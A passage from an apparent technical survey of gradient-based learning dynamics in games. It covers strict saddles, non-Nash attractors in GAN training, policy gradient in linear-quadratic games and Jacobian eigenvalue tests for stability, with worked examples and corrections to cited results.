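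With g = 0.1, gradient play multiplies the displacement along (1, 1) by 0.7 per step and the displacement along (1, −1) by 1.1. Players who start at (1.01, 0.99) are about 0.05 from the origin after ten steps, but after fifty steps they are near (1.17, −1.17) and still moving away. Only players who start on the line x = y converge to the origin.

Both players benefit from leaving this equilibrium. Each player's loss is −1.5t² at (t, −t) and zero at the origin. This is a potential game, and the origin is a saddle of its potential function, x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2.

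*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) finds a similar instability at worst-case equilibria. The price of anarchy compares the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium with the lowest total cost the players could achieve. At the worst-case equilibrium that the paper analyses, the Hessian of the potential function has a negative eigenvalue, so gradient flow under any positive definite metric moves away from that equilibrium. The paper uses a separate argument for rules such as replicator dynamics, whose metric can vanish at pure strategies.

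### An attractor that is not a Nash equilibrium

Now let a = 2, d = −1, b = 2 and c = −2, so the losses are x² + 2xy and −y²/2 − 2xy. When x = 0, player 2's loss is −y²/2, and any move away from y = 0 lowers it, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. But the eigenvalues of J = [[2, 2], [−2, −1]] are 0.5 ± 1.32i, which have positive real part, so the origin attracts gradient play.

Suppose the players start at (0, 1). Player 2's slope is −2x − y = −1, so at first player 2 increases y. Player 1's slope is 2x + 2y = 2, so player 1 decreases x. Once x is below −y/2, player 2's slope is positive and player 2 starts to decrease y. With g = 0.1, this happens after four steps, when y has risen to 1.22. Their path then spirals inwards, shrinking by about 4% per step on average.

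Player 2 would gain by leaving the origin only if player 1 stayed there. If player 1 always played its best response, x = −y, player 2's loss would be 1.5y², which is smallest at y = 0.

The symmetric part here is S = [[2, 0], [0, −1]], so the antisymmetric part makes the point attracting. The SOS condition excludes every such point because it requires S to be positive definite.

The origin is an attractor of this kind whenever a > 0 > d, a + d > 0 and ad > bc. These inequalities are strict, so they still hold after any sufficiently small change to the parameters. Such attractors also occur in zero-sum games. The gradients in this example are the same as in the game where player 1 minimises x² + 2xy + y²/2 and player 2 maximises it.

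### The avoidance theorem

In the first game, the starting points that lead to the repelling equilibrium form a line, which has no area. Mazumdar and colleagues proved a general version. If the losses are twice continuously differentiable, J never stretches a vector by more than a factor L, and the step size is below 1/L, then the starting points from which gradient play converges to a strict saddle have measure zero, meaning no volume in the space of joint choices. Players who start at a random point therefore converge to a strict saddle with probability zero, even if that point is drawn from a tiny ball around the saddle.

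The proof adapts a 2016 argument about gradient descent on a single function. Let G(x) = x − gξ(x) be one round of gradient play, with the same step size g for every player.

1. G is a diffeomorphism, a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse. If G(x) = G(y), then x − y = g(ξ(x) − ξ(y)), which has length at most gL|x − y|. Since gL < 1, this forces x = y. The derivative of G is I − gJ, which is invertible because every eigenvalue of gJ is smaller than 1 in size.
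2. At a strict saddle p, some eigenvalue z of J has negative real part, so |1 − gz| > 1 and displacements in that direction grow. The stable manifold theorem then gives a small ball B around p and a smooth surface W inside it, with fewer dimensions than the whole space, such that every path that stays in B forever lies in W. Since W lacks at least one dimension, it has measure zero.
3. A path that converges to p enters B at some round t and never leaves again, so at round t it is in W. Its starting point is therefore in the set that G carries into W in t rounds. This set has measure zero too, because a smooth inverse can't turn a set without volume into a set with volume.
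4. There is one such set for each t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. A game may have infinitely many strict saddles, but countably many of the balls cover all of them.

The first step of the argument requires the bound on the step size. If a player's loss has curvature exactly 1/g over some interval, a single round moves every point in that interval to the same place. If that place is the player's coordinate at a strict saddle, a region of starting points could converge to the saddle.

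The theorem applies to every strict saddle, including those that are Nash equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues also tested how often such equilibria occur in linear-quadratic games.

### Two corrections

Mazumdar and colleagues also claim that every nondegenerate differential Nash equilibrium is either attracting or a strict saddle. They first note that each player's own Hessian is positive definite, so the eigenvalues of J have a positive sum and at least one has positive real part. They then argue that no eigenvalue can have real part zero, because J is invertible. That step is wrong, because invertibility rules out zero eigenvalues but not purely imaginary ones.

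With two players who control one number each, the mistake does no harm, because two purely imaginary eigenvalues would add up to zero. With three such players it matters. Let

J = [[1, 0, 3], [0, 2, 5], [−2, 2, 1]].

The players' own curvatures are 1, 2 and 1, and the determinant is 4, so this is a nondegenerate differential Nash equilibrium. The eigenvalues are 4, i and −i, so the equilibrium is neither attracting nor a strict saddle. The same matrix gives a two-player example if one player controls the first two numbers. If the losses are exactly quadratic, the flow settles into circling the equilibrium, and gradient play spirals outwards at any fixed step size, as in the game with losses xy and −xy. Gradient play still avoids the equilibrium from almost all starting points when g is below 1/L, because the proof requires only one multiplier outside the unit circle.

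Such cases are rare, since a small change to the losses usually moves the imaginary pair off the axis. Doubling player 2's loss, for instance, doubles the second row and gives

J = [[1, 0, 3], [0, 4, 10], [−2, 2, 1]],

whose eigenvalues are about 6.9 and −0.45 ± 0.98i. The equilibrium is now a strict saddle.

This second matrix also shows a problem with the avoidance theorem, which Mazumdar and colleagues state for players with different step sizes. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of the players' step sizes. The displacement then obeys δ(t+1) = (I − ΓJ)δ(t), so convergence depends on the eigenvalues of ΓJ. If player 1 takes steps twice as long as the others, the first row doubles and the eigenvalues become about 6.5 and 0.27 ± 1.55i, up to a common factor. With small enough steps, every nearby start now converges to the strict saddle. The theorem is correct if "strict saddle" refers to ΓJ instead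 of J.

Chasnov and colleagues point out that learning rates can make an equilibrium stable or unstable in this way. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) adds that they change the basins of attraction, so players who start from the same place can end at different equilibria if their learning rates differ. In the game with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2, however, no choice of step sizes makes the equilibrium stable. The product of the eigenvalues of ΓJ is the product of the step sizes times ad − bc = −3, so one eigenvalue is always negative.

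### Learning from noisy gradients

Many learners only have estimates of their gradients, as in GAN training, which usually computes them from a random batch of images. Mazumdar and colleagues model this by adding a random error w_i, with mean zero and bounded variance, to player i's gradient at every round. All players use the same step sizes, which shrink over time so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1/t. If the joint choice stays bounded and the noise satisfies one more condition, the players converge to a strict saddle with probability zero.

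The noise w must also push in every direction, meaning that there is a positive constant such that, for every unit vector v, the expected value of the positive part of w·v is at least that constant. Without this condition, the noise could keep the players on the surface W, along which they approach the saddle. In the game with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2, noise that pushes the players off the line x = y is enough to start the growth along (1, −1). This version therefore doesn't need a random starting point.

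Mazumdar and colleagues impose the condition on each player's noise separately, but their proof relies on a 1990 theorem by Pemantle that requires it of the joint noise. The difference matters when the players' errors are correlated. In the same game, if both players always receive the same error and start on the line x = y, they stay on it and converge to the saddle. Pemantle's theorem also requires bounded noise, so the proof doesn't cover normally distributed errors, although their variance is finite.

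### What the theorem leaves possible

Players that avoid strict saddles may still cycle, move chaotically or diverge. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that noisy learners also avoid unstable cycles when their choices lie on a closed surface such as a torus, but a stable cycle can attract them.

For a firmer guarantee, they define Morse–Smale games, which have finitely many rest points and cycles. None of these is borderline between stable and unstable, and every path of the flow leads to one of them. Noisy gradient learners in such a game converge with probability one to a stable cycle or to an attracting point, which may not be a Nash equilibrium.

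### Are non-Nash attractors artefacts?

Mazumdar and colleagues consider convergence to non-Nash attractors undesirable because at least one player could lower its loss there by moving alone. They think such a point may have no meaning in the game and be an artefact of the players' algorithms. They suggest that these attractors may explain some of the difficulty of training GANs.

In *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) construct a zero-sum game with two scalar variables and four attractors, only three of which are local Nash equilibria. Gradient play can reach any of the four, depending on where it starts. They also train a small GAN, with four hidden layers of 16 neurons in each network, to reproduce eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. Plain gradient play soon produced only some of the clusters. From the same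 initial weights, a modified rule whose only attractors are local Nash equilibria learned all eight. This is one small GAN, and missing some clusters doesn't by itself show that plain gradient play had reached a non-Nash attractor.

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, examined where GAN training ends up in practice. They trained GANs on three datasets: 10,000 samples from a mixture of two bell curves, the MNIST handwritten digits, and the CIFAR10 colour photographs. On each dataset they used two losses, the original "non-saturating" loss and WGAN-GP. WGAN-GP is based on a distance between the real and generated data, and it penalises the discriminator, the network that tells real examples from generated ones, if its output changes too steeply.

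At the best point of each run, they checked that ξ was small and computed the largest eigenvalues of J and of each player's own Hessian. Finding every eigenvalue would have taken too much computation, but one clearly negative eigenvalue of a player's own Hessian is enough to show that a point is not a local Nash equilibrium.

In all six combinations of loss and dataset, the generator was at a saddle of its own loss. The discriminator was also at a saddle of its own loss with the non-saturating loss on CIFAR10. The generators still worked well as measured by the Inception score, which uses a classifier to rate how recognisable and varied images are. On MNIST, the score was 8.97 with the non-saturating loss and 9.46 with WGAN-GP, compared with 9.9 for real digits. On CIFAR10, the scores were 7.33 and 7.65, respectively. Berard and colleagues therefore question whether a GAN needs to reach a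 Nash equilibrium to have a good generator.

Berard and colleagues have stronger evidence that these points are not Nash equilibria than that the points attract gradient play. The largest eigenvalues of J can't rule out a small one with negative real part, and some of the computed eigenvalues did have negative real part in the WGAN-GP run on the bell curves. The reported runs used extragradient methods, which take a trial step and then update with the gradient found there. These methods can converge to points that plain gradient play moves away from. Plain gradient descent was unstable when they tried it on the bell curves.

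They use a small game to explain how a generator can rest at a saddle. The generator controls θ₁ and θ₂, and the discriminator controls φ. At the point θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, φ = 0, the generator's loss with φ held fixed is (θ₂ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ − 1)², so the generator could lower its loss by changing θ₁. But when θ₁ changes, the discriminator changes φ, which rotates the saddle until the direction that led downhill leads uphill. The eigenvalues of J are about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i. Their real parts are all positive, so the point is attracting. For a similar reason, a ball can stay at the centre of a saddle that rotates fast enough.

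Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested whether a trained generator could lower its loss while the discriminator stayed fixed. They trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six experiments the generator's loss fell quickly, so the trained networks were not at a local Nash equilibrium. As the loss fell, the images lost their quality completely.

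Some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium. In one of Farnia and Ozdaglar's examples, the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1. The generator turns standard normal noise z into wz + u, with w between −1 and 1, so its output can't spread as widely as the real data. The discriminator chooses a function D with slope between −1 and 1 to maximize the average of D on real data minus its average on generated data.

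The generator gets closest to the data with w = 1 and u = 0. The discriminator's best reply is D(x) = |x|, because the real data lie further from zero. But against |x|, the generator can lower its loss by increasing u, which moves all its output away from zero. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that no other pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium either. When the generator can reproduce the data exactly, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator is constant. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry's premise that the optimal solution of a GAN is a local Nash equilibrium holds in that case, but not in general.

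### Taking turns

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong standard for GANs because it assumes the players move simultaneously, whereas in the usual formulation the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. They define a local minimax point, at which the first player's choice is locally best when the second player responds with its best nearby choice.

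For example, suppose the first player chooses x to minimise −x² + 5xy − y² and the second chooses y to maximise it. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because when y = 0 the first player's loss is −x². But the second player's best response is y = 5x/2, which makes the first player's loss 5.25x², so the origin is a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues prove that when the second player learns arbitrarily faster than the first, the points where gradient learning settles are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) shows that gradient algorithms often fail to converge to local minimax points in those degenerate cases.

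Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, reach a similar conclusion using the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses knowing that a follower will respond optimally. Suppose each player in a zero-sum game controls one number, and the follower's own curvature a is positive at a non-Nash attractor. When the follower responds optimally to the leader's moves, the leader's loss has curvature (ad − bc)/a. An attractor requires ad > bc, so this curvature is positive and the point is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In their GAN experiments, simultaneous gradient play converged to some non-Nash points that were Stackelberg equilibria, and both networks performed well at those points.

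With more variables, a non-Nash attractor may not be a Stackelberg equilibrium for either order of play. Fiez and colleagues show that it can be one only if the leader's own Hessian has no more negative eigenvalues than the follower has variables, because the follower needs a way to counter each direction in which the leader would otherwise gain.

The usefulness of a non-Nash attractor depends partly on who controls the learning rates. In the game with a = 2, d = −1, b = 2 and c = −2, the eigenvalues of ΓJ sum to 2g₁ − g₂, so the origin is an attractor only while player 2's step size is less than twice player 1's. An independent player 2 could escape by taking longer steps, because player 1 would then react too slowly to hold it there. Step sizes don't affect whether the origin is a Nash equilibrium. In a GAN, one engineer sets both learning rates and judges the result by the images, so the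 engineer needn't reject a point just because a move would lower only the generator's loss.

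## 2020: policy gradient in linear-quadratic games, a test of how often equilibria are missed

Gradient learners almost never reach a Nash equilibrium that is a strict saddle, but the avoidance theorem doesn't establish how common such equilibria are. Mazumdar and colleagues measured their frequency in linear-quadratic games, a standard model in control theory and a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning.

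### The game

In a linear-quadratic game, N players act on one shared system. Its state is a vector z, which changes at each time step according to

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + B_N u_N(t).

Here u_i(t) is player i's action, A describes how the system moves by itself, and B_i describes how player i's action changes it. Player i's loss at each step is zᵀQ_i z + u_iᵀR_i u_i, where Q_i and R_i are positive definite, and its total loss is the expected sum over all future steps from a random starting state. Each player therefore wants to bring the state to zero without acting too strongly, but players may weight parts of the state differently.

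Each player follows a linear feedback rule u_i = −K_i z and learns the matrix K_i. Policy gradient, a common method in reinforcement learning, changes the parameters of a decision rule in the direction that lowers its expected loss. When all players use it at once in this game, it is gradient play with K_1, …, K_N as the choices. Player i's own gradient is

2(R_iK_i − B_iᵀP_iĀ)Σ,

where Ā = A − B₁K₁ − … − B_N K_N describes the system's motion when everyone acts, zᵀP_i z is player i's future loss from state z, and Σ is the expected sum of zzᵀ over time.

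The losses are not convex in the players' rules, and they are infinite if the rules let the state grow without bound. But Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, proved that every zero of ξ is a Nash equilibrium as long as Σ is invertible. This is because, when the other players' rules are fixed, player i faces a single-player control problem in which a zero gradient implies an optimal rule. These games therefore have no non-Nash attractors, and if the players' rules converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium.

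Setting the gradients to zero gives R_iK_i = B_iᵀP_iĀ for every player. Together with the equations that define the P_i, these are the coupled Riccati equations. A numerical solver can find the equilibrium from them without simulating any learning, so linear-quadratic games are a fair test of whether learning reaches it. With only one player, policy gradient provably finds the optimal rule, so a failure with several players comes from their interaction.

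### A saddle that can be computed by hand

The simplest case already shows how an equilibrium can be missed. Let the state be a single number with z(t+1) = 2.5z(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t), and let each player pay z²/2 + u_i² per step. If z starts at 1, player i's loss is (½ + K_i²)/(1 − s²), where s = 2.5 − K₁ − K₂ must lie between −1 and 1. At K₁ = K₂ = 1 both gradients are zero, and

J = [[8, 8.89], [8.89, 8]],

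with eigenvalues 16.89 and −0.89. The equilibrium is a strict saddle. If player 2 does slightly less, player 1's best response is to make up for more than the whole difference, which lets player 2 do less still.

This game has two other equilibria, and both attract gradient play. In each, one player has a gain K of about 1.83 and the other about 0.27. The player with the larger gain loses 4.57 and the other loses 0.68, whereas both lose 2 at the symmetric equilibrium. Gradient play that misses one equilibrium may therefore still reach another, so the share of games with a strict saddle is not the same as the share in which learning fails to reach any equilibrium.

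### How often the equilibrium is a saddle

The avoidance theorem doesn't apply directly to these games, because it assumes that J is bounded everywhere, and here the losses can become infinite. Mazumdar and colleagues proved a local version. If the Nash equilibrium is a strict saddle and the starting states vary in every direction, then within some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, policy gradient with small enough steps converges to it from only a measure-zero set of starting rules. If the players use different step sizes, the saddle condition must hold for ΓJ instead of J.

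J has no simple formula when the state has several dimensions, so Mazumdar and colleagues searched for saddles numerically. In their 2020 journal article, they used two players with one control each and a two-dimensional state, so each player learned two numbers. For each setting of the cost parameters, they drew 1,000 random matrices A, solved for the equilibrium, computed J there by automatic differentiation, and checked the real parts of its eigenvalues. They repeated this ten times. The equilibrium was a strict saddle in up to about 25% of the games.

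The article gives the range both as 0% to 25% and as at least 5%. The second lower limit is the right one for its charts, which all use B₂ = (0, 1). The conference paper makes clear where the zero comes from. Its settings are

B₁ = (1, 1), B₂ = (b, 1), Q₁ = diag(0.01, 1), Q₂ = diag(1, q), R₁ = 0.01, R₂ = r,

and each entry of A is uniform between 0 and 1. With b = 0, at least 5% of the games had a strict saddle for every q and r they tried, and about 25% did when q = 0.01 and r was near 0.35. They found none when they varied b between −0.5 and 0.5 with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1.

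These results are inconsistent, because b = 0 lies inside the last range, and the other two experiments imply a frequency of at least 5% there. A strict saddle persists under small changes to the game, so the frequency can't drop from 5% to zero as soon as b moves away from 0. One of the experiments probably used different settings from those the paper lists.

The percentages also depend on the choice of games, in which the players' interests conflict strongly. Player 1 cares a hundred times more about the second coordinate of the state than about the first. When q is small, player 2 cares mostly about the first, but with b = 0 its action affects that coordinate only a step later, through A. In an earlier draft with other costs and entries of A between −1 and 1, the highest frequency was 20%. These figures are not estimates of how often policy gradient would miss an equilibrium in games that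 arise in practice.

### Cycles around the equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues ran policy gradient in two of the games they had found, with q = 0.147, r = 0.01 and b = 0, to see where the players go instead. At the equilibrium of the first game, J has eigenvalues 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. At the equilibrium of the second, the eigenvalues are 9.76, 0.54 and −0.01 ± 0.08i. The players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05.

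In both games the players moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a stable cycle around it, reaching the same cycle from different starting points. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that such cycles can occur with arbitrarily small steps, unlike the oscillations a single learner produces by taking steps that are too large. The players' rules, averaged over time, didn't match the equilibrium either, so Singh and colleagues' result for two-action games, that average payoffs converge to equilibrium payoffs, doesn't carry over here. A three-player game also ended in a cycle.

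### Does noise restore convergence?

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, proved convergence to the Nash equilibrium for a different version of the game. It ends after T steps, noise with covariance W disturbs the state at every step, and each player learns a separate matrix K_i for each time step. They also assume that the equilibrium is unique.

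The main theorem is about natural policy gradient, which multiplies each player's gradient by the inverse of the state's covariance matrix. The method converges to the Nash equilibrium at a geometric rate if the noise is large enough relative to a combination of the game's other parameters and the step size is small enough. Plain policy gradient also converges, but under stricter conditions. The measure of progress is the loss each player would have if all the others already played their equilibrium rules.

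Hambly and colleagues argue that noise helps the players avoid the convergence failures that Mazumdar and colleagues observed. In their experiments, natural policy gradient converged in a finite version of Mazumdar and colleagues' setting, given suitable starting policies and step sizes. It also converged in a game with less noise than the theorem requires.

Their own equations suggest that noise is not what makes the difference. With known parameters, the natural policy gradient update at each time step is

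K_i ← K_i − 2g(R_iK_i − B_iᵀP_i(A − B₁K₁ − … − B_N K_N)),

where P_i now describes player i's future loss from the next step on. The noise covariance W does not appear in this update or in the recursion for P_i. Players who start with the same rules and use the same step size therefore follow the same path at every noise level. Noise does affect plain policy gradient, through Σ, and it can help players who must estimate their gradients from data.

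The separate rules for each time step matter more. At the last step, P_i is the cost matrix for the final state, so the players' updates there are linear and don't depend on their rules for any other step. Once those rules converge, P_i converges for the step before, and so on back to the start. Natural policy gradient with small step sizes therefore converges from every starting point if, at each time step, every eigenvalue of a certain matrix has positive real part. The matrix has diagonal blocks R_i + B_iᵀP_iB_i and off-diagonal blocks B_iᵀP_iB_j, with each P_i taken at the equilibrium.

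This condition always holds when the state is a single number and there are two players with one control each, because the matrix then has a positive trace and a positive determinant. In the game z(t+1) = 2.5z(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t), natural policy gradient over a long but finite horizon therefore converges to an equilibrium in which both gains are close to 1 except in the last few steps. This is almost the same symmetric equilibrium that players move away from when each must use one fixed rule forever.

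In other games the condition fails, and then noise can't help. Suppose a game lasts one step, and players 1 and 2 add u₁ and u₂ to the first and second coordinates of the state, respectively. If y is the state after the step, let their losses be

y₁² + 4y₁y₂ + 5y₂² + u₁²/2 and 5y₁² + 4y₁y₂ + y₂² + u₂²/2.

For any starting state, J is [[3, 4], [4, 3]], with eigenvalues 7 and −1. The only equilibrium is a strict saddle, and it remains one when the players learn feedback rules. Noise in the state adds a constant to each player's expected loss, so it doesn't change the gradients.

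The theorem is consistent with this example, because its condition excludes the game at every noise level. If W and the covariance of the starting state grow by the same factor, both sides of the condition grow equally, so scaling up all the noise doesn't help to satisfy it. The condition is easier to satisfy when the players have little influence on the state. In Hambly and colleagues' two-player example, the game has two steps and a unit of control moves the state by only about 0.05. The condition also holds in large populations if each player's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

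### Special structures that guarantee convergence

In two-player zero-sum games, the interaction terms cancel in S, leaving only the players' own Hessians. Mazumdar and colleagues used this to prove that every differential Nash equilibrium of such a game attracts gradient play, so the saddles they found in general-sum games cannot occur here. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, gave global guarantees for methods in which one player solves its problem in an inner loop before the other takes a step. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) covers a version where one player leads and the other responds.

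Convergence proofs for general-sum games need other restrictions. *Reinforcement Learning in Nonzero-sum Linear Quadratic Deep Structured Games* (2020) proves that policy gradient converges globally when players are identical and affect each other only through the population's total state and action. This restriction reduces the proof to the single-player case. In a simulation with 100 players, natural policy gradient reached the equilibrium faster than plain gradient descent.

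Without such structure, there is no general guarantee of convergence. According to *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024), even natural policy gradient may fail to converge in games without noise unless the players choose their initial policies and step sizes carefully.

### Learners who don't know they have opponents

Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, studied players with even less information. Each player sees only the state and its own actions, doesn't know the matrices A and B_i, and assumes it is the only player. It keeps its rule fixed for a period, adding small random variations to its actions, and then fits a linear model of the state to the data from that period. It computes the best rule for this model and uses it in the next, longer period.

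Each player's model wrongly leaves out the other players, but because they follow linear rules, their effect on the state is also linear and becomes part of the fitted model. Instead of the true A, player i estimates A − Σ_{j≠i} B_jK_j, which is all it needs to respond to the others' current rules. Each update is therefore approximately a best response to what the other players did in the last period.

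The players' rules converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability one if four assumptions hold. The most important is that one round of exact best responses multiplies the distance from the joint rules to the equilibrium by at most a fixed factor ζ < 1, wherever they start. This also makes the equilibrium unique. Another is that the state stays stable under every combination of rules the players may use. If each period is λ times as long as the last and the random variations shrink at the rate that is best for a single learner, the error falls roughly as t^(−1/4), or more slowly if ζ is above λ^(−1/4).

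Chu and colleagues tested this on a market in which two firms choose quantities and the price adjusts gradually. In three versions of the market, ζ was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the fitted convergence rates were between t^(−0.25) and t^(−0.27), close to the prediction. When a regulator published total output, the firms reached the equilibrium about six times faster.

They then broke the assumptions one at a time, with 200 runs each. When the allowed rules included some that made the price unstable, the price exploded in 52% of runs, and the firms converged to the equilibrium in the other 48%. In a market with four firms, the derivative of the best-response map at the only equilibrium found had an eigenvalue of size 1.116, so best responses moved the firms away from it. All 200 runs oscillated between two points, each of which was the firms' joint best response to the other.

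Best-response learning can be unstable in this way even when gradient play converges. Suppose four players each choose one number, each player's cost has curvature 1 in their own number, and each unit of another player's choice adds 0.4 to the slope of that cost. If all four start at the same distance from the equilibrium, simultaneous best responses multiply that distance by 1.2 in every round and reverse its sign. But J has eigenvalues 0.6 and 2.2, so gradient play with small steps converges. In the two-player game with z(t+1) = 2.5z(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t), both methods move away from the symmetric equilibrium.

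## 2019 to 2021: reading stability from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian

In the linear-quadratic games, Mazumdar and colleagues had to compute J at every equilibrium to learn whether it attracted gradient play. Chasnov and colleagues looked for stability rules that depend only on the type of game.

They open with an example showing that the shape of the losses does not determine whether a point is a Nash equilibrium or attracts gradient play. Let player 1 minimise x²/2 − y²/8 while player 2 maximises it. The origin is a Nash equilibrium and attracts gradient play. Rotating this function by 60 degrees gives x²/32 + 11y²/32 − (5√3/16)xy, which has the same saddle shape, but the players now move across it in different directions. At the origin, player 2 is now at a minimum of the function it wants to maximise, so the origin is no longer a Nash equilibrium. It also no longer attracts gradient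 play, because the trace of J is 1/16 − 11/16, which is negative.

### Two players with one number each

With J = [[a, b], [c, d]], the trace a + d and the determinant ad − bc decide whether the point attracts. Chasnov and colleagues rewrite the four entries as

m = (a + d)/2, h = (a − d)/2, p = (b + c)/2, z = (b − c)/2.

Here m is the players' average curvature and h is half the difference between their curvatures. The interaction splits into a potential part p and a zero-sum part z. If z = 0, then b = c and J is symmetric, as in a potential game. If p = 0, then b = −c, as in a zero-sum game. Since ad = m² − h² and bc = p² − z², the eigenvalues of J are

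λ = m ± √(h² + p² − z²).

The three tests for a zero of ξ now read as follows:

- It is a differential Nash equilibrium if m > |h|.
- It attracts gradient play if m > 0 and m² + z² > h² + p².
- It is an SOS equilibrium if m > 0 and m² > h² + p².

The conditions for a point to be attracting and to be SOS differ only by the term z². A stronger zero-sum interaction can make a point attracting but cannot stop it from being attracting, and a stronger potential interaction has the opposite effect.

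In a potential game z is zero, so a point is attracting exactly when it is SOS, and every attracting point is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game p is zero, so every differential Nash equilibrium is attracting, but a large z can also make a non-Nash point attracting. If the players' curvatures cancel (m = 0), the players at best circle the point. If the curvatures are equal (h = 0), every attracting point is a Nash equilibrium.

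If player 2 learns τ times as fast as player 1, the second row of J is multiplied by τ, so the trace becomes a + τd and the determinant becomes τ(ad − bc). The sign of the determinant does not depend on τ. At a differential Nash equilibrium a and d are both positive, so the trace is positive for every τ. Whether the equilibrium attracts or repels therefore does not depend on the ratio of learning rates.

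A non-Nash attractor is more fragile. If a < 0 < d and the determinant is positive, the point attracts only while τ > |a|/d. Chasnov and colleagues illustrate this with a nonlinear game in which each player chooses an angle. In one version, J = [[−0.4, 1], [−1, 1]] at the origin, which attracts when the players learn at equal rates but repels when player 2 learns at a hundredth of player 1's rate. The change happens at τ = 0.4. In another version, J = [[−0.5, 0.5], [−1.1, 0.5]]. Its trace is zero, so the linearised dynamics circle the origin at equal rates. Doubling player 2's rate makes the origin attract, although player 1 is at a maximum of its own loss there.

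### From numbers to vectors

When each player chooses a vector, J has blocks:

J = [[H₁, B], [C, H₂]],

where H₁ and H₂ are the players' own Hessians. Chasnov and colleagues reduce this case to two-by-two matrices with a tool called the quadratic numerical range. Take a vector v of length 1 for player 1 and a vector w of length 1 for player 2, with complex entries allowed, and form

J(v, w) = [[v\*H₁v, v\*Bw], [w\*Cv, w\*H₂w]].

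For real v and w, J(v, w) is the Jacobian of a smaller game in which player 1 can move only along v and player 2 only along w. The quadratic numerical range is the set of eigenvalues of all the matrices J(v, w).

It contains every eigenvalue of J. Suppose λ is an eigenvalue with eigenvector (αv, βw), where v and w have length 1 and α and β are numbers. Multiplying the first block row of the eigenvalue equation by v\* and the second by w\* gives

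α v\*H₁v + β v\*Bw = λα and α w\*Cv + β w\*H₂w = λβ,

which means that λ is also an eigenvalue of J(v, w). So if every J(v, w) has eigenvalues with positive real part, J does too, and the point attracts.

An older tool, the numerical range, is the set of values u\*Ju over all vectors u of length 1. The real part of u\*Ju is u\*Su, so this set lies to the right of the imaginary axis exactly when S is positive definite. The quadratic numerical range is a subset of it, so it can lie to the right of the axis even when the numerical range does not. For a = d = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, the numerical range is a disc of radius 2 around 1, which crosses the imaginary axis, but the quadratic numerical range is the single point 1.

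### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game C = −Bᵀ. Write a = v\*H₁v, d = w\*H₂w and ζ = v\*Bw. The numbers a and d are real because the own Hessians are symmetric. If player 2 learns at τ times the speed of player 1, the two-by-two matrices are

[[a, ζ], [−τζ̄, τd]],

where ζ̄ is the complex conjugate of ζ. The trace is a + τd and the determinant is τ(ad + |ζ|²). At a differential Nash equilibrium a and d are positive for every v and w, so the trace and the determinant are positive real numbers, and both eigenvalues have positive real part. Every differential Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game therefore attracts gradient play at every ratio of learning rates, provided the steps are small enough. Mazumdar and colleagues had already proved this for equal rates.

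The same matrices also bound the eigenvalues at equal rates. If λ is real, it lies between a and d. If it is complex, its real part is (a + d)/2 and its imaginary part is at most |ζ|. Let μ and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the two players' own Hessians, and let ‖B‖ be the largest factor by which B stretches a vector. Then every eigenvalue of J has real part between μ and M and imaginary part at most ‖B‖, so any step size below 2μ/(M² + ‖B‖²) is small enough for gradient learning to converge when it starts near the equilibrium.

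The converse fails for vectors as it does for numbers. Chasnov and colleagues give the example

f(x, y) = −x₁² + 3x₂² − 2y₁² − 6y₂² + b(2x₁y₁ + x₂y₂),

which player 1 minimises by choosing x₁ and x₂ and player 2 maximises by choosing y₁ and y₂. The origin is never a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 can lower f by changing x₁. The game splits into two separate pairs of variables. For x₁ and y₁ the Jacobian is [[−2, 2b], [−2b, 4]], with trace 2 and determinant 4b² − 8. For x₂ and y₂ both eigenvalues always have positive real part. So the origin attracts gradient play when |b| > √2 and is a strict saddle when |b| < √2. At b = 2, the x₁ and y₁ pair has eigenvalues 1 ± 2.65i.

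This example also shows that the quadratic numerical range can't prove that a point repels. If v points along x₁ and w along y₂, which don't interact, J(v, w) has eigenvalues −2 and 12 for every b, so the range always includes −2, even when the origin attracts.

### Potential games

In a potential game, J is symmetric, so S = J and its eigenvalues are real. Every attracting point is therefore SOS, which makes it a differential Nash equilibrium.

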